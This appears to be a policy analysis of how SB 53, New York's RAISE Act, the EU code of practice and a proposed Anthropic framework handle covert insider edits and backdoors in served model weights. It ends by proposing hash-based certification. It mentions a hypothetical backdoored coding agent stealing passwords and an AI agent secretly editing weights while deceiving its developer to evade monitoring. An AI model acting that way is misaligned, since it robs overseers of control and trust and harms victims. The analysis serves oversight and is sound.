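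The law therefore mentions both modification and insiders, but it only requires companies to describe their practices and sets no minimum standard. A company that described its access controls but never compared its served weights with a reference copy would probably comply. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, which gives companies a reason to be careful about what they promise. Both Anthropic and OpenAI keep their legal compliance documents separate from their voluntary ones. Anthropic says it addresses SB 53 in separate compliance frameworks, so missing a goal in its roadmap would probably not break the law.

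The better reading of "unreleased" is that it covers weights until outsiders can download them. People who use Claude or ChatGPT receive the model's answers but not its weights, so those weights would still count as unreleased. If the word instead meant "not yet launched", the clause would stop applying as soon as a company began serving the model to the public, which is when an edit could affect the most people.

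Two other documents support this reading. Under the EU's code of practice, companies are to maintain their security measures until the weights are publicly available for download or securely deleted. OpenAI's framework applies mainly to models already deployed to outsiders, yet it has a section on protecting unreleased weights, which would have little purpose if deployment counted as release. California's courts have not settled the point, but a company that serves a closed model would be unwise to assume that the clause doesn't apply.

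Under this reading, the clause also stops covering a model's weights once the company publishes them, as Moonshot AI did with Kimi K3, even though an insider could still edit the copy the company serves. The clause doesn't cover system prompts either, so it wouldn't apply to unauthorized changes like the ones to Grok in 2025.

### When does an edit have to be reported?

SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These incidents include unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of a model's weights "that results in death or bodily injury".

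Suppose an insider plants a backdoor in a coding agent and uses it to steal passwords from 1,000 companies, which lose a total of $200 million. Nobody is physically hurt, so the edit doesn't meet this definition. The law also counts harm from a "catastrophic risk", but that generally requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The company therefore wouldn't have to report the edit to the state's AI safety reporting system, though data breach laws might require it to tell the victims. It would have even less to report if it found the backdoor before anyone used it.

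A secret edit might trigger a report sooner if an AI agent made it than if an engineer did. SB 53 also requires a report when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk, even if nobody is hurt. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count. An agent's secret edit could meet this definition, which covers only deception by a model.

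New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes effect on January 1, 2027, and gives large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. The bill that lawmakers passed in June 2025 listed theft of weights and unauthorized access to them among possible incidents, but not modification. Later amendments brought the law closer to California's.

In the European Union, duties for providers of general-purpose AI models began on August 2, 2025, and the European Commission's power to enforce them followed a year later. Companies can show they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which Meta declined to sign in 2025. Under the code, a company must set a security goal that names the attackers it intends to withstand, including insiders. The goal must cover unauthorized access, unauthorized release and theft. An insider's edit would usually involve unauthorized access, but an engineer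 who misused valid access to the weights might argue that their edit did not.

The code gives companies five days to file an initial report on a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model. A covert edit to the weights could well qualify, and unlike in California, reporting wouldn't depend on someone being injured. The code gives theft of weights as an example, though, so a company that found a small edit with no known victims would have to judge whether the breach was serious.

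### A proposal to count malicious edits

In June, Anthropic (2026) proposed a broader definition of a critical safety incident in its *Advanced AI Framework*, written mainly for the US federal government. The definition would include "unauthorized, deliberate, malicious modification" of a covered model's weights, even if the modification hurt no one. A developer would have 15 days to tell a government agency, starting when it discovered the incident or learned facts that gave it a reasonable belief that one had occurred.

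Under this definition, the backdoor that stole passwords would be reportable, and so would a backdoor that the company found before anyone used it. The proposal would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The reports would be exempt from public records laws, which should make companies less reluctant to admit an insider attack.

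Malice is hard to establish within 15 days, especially if the engineer says the edit was a repair that went wrong. A company could use that uncertainty to delay, although the "reasonable belief" standard limits how long. The word "unauthorized" is a bigger problem when the insider is an executive. If a chief executive orders a secret change and the company's rules allow the chief executive to approve changes, the edit may count as authorized. Requiring at least two people to approve any change to served weights would close much of this gap, because an edit without the second approval would be unauthorized no matter who ordered it.

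Anthropic also wants developers to maintain security programs that are "robust to external and insider threats", and to test them with simulated attacks that cover weights and insiders. Developers would tell the agency what kinds of weaknesses they found and how far they had fixed them. Independent evaluators with no financial interest in the company would examine its most capable models and publish a review. The agency could seek penalties if a developer failed to carry out required evaluations or report incidents.

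Even this proposal doesn't require anyone to compare the served weights with the ones the evaluators examined. A duty to report edits is of little use if the company can't detect them or never checks for them. A short addition would fix this by having the developer certify at regular intervals that its servers were running the weights the evaluators had tested and hashed, or an approved conversion of them. The proposal already includes an annual certification that the company has followed its safety framework, with penalties for material misrepresentation, and that certificate could include the hashes.
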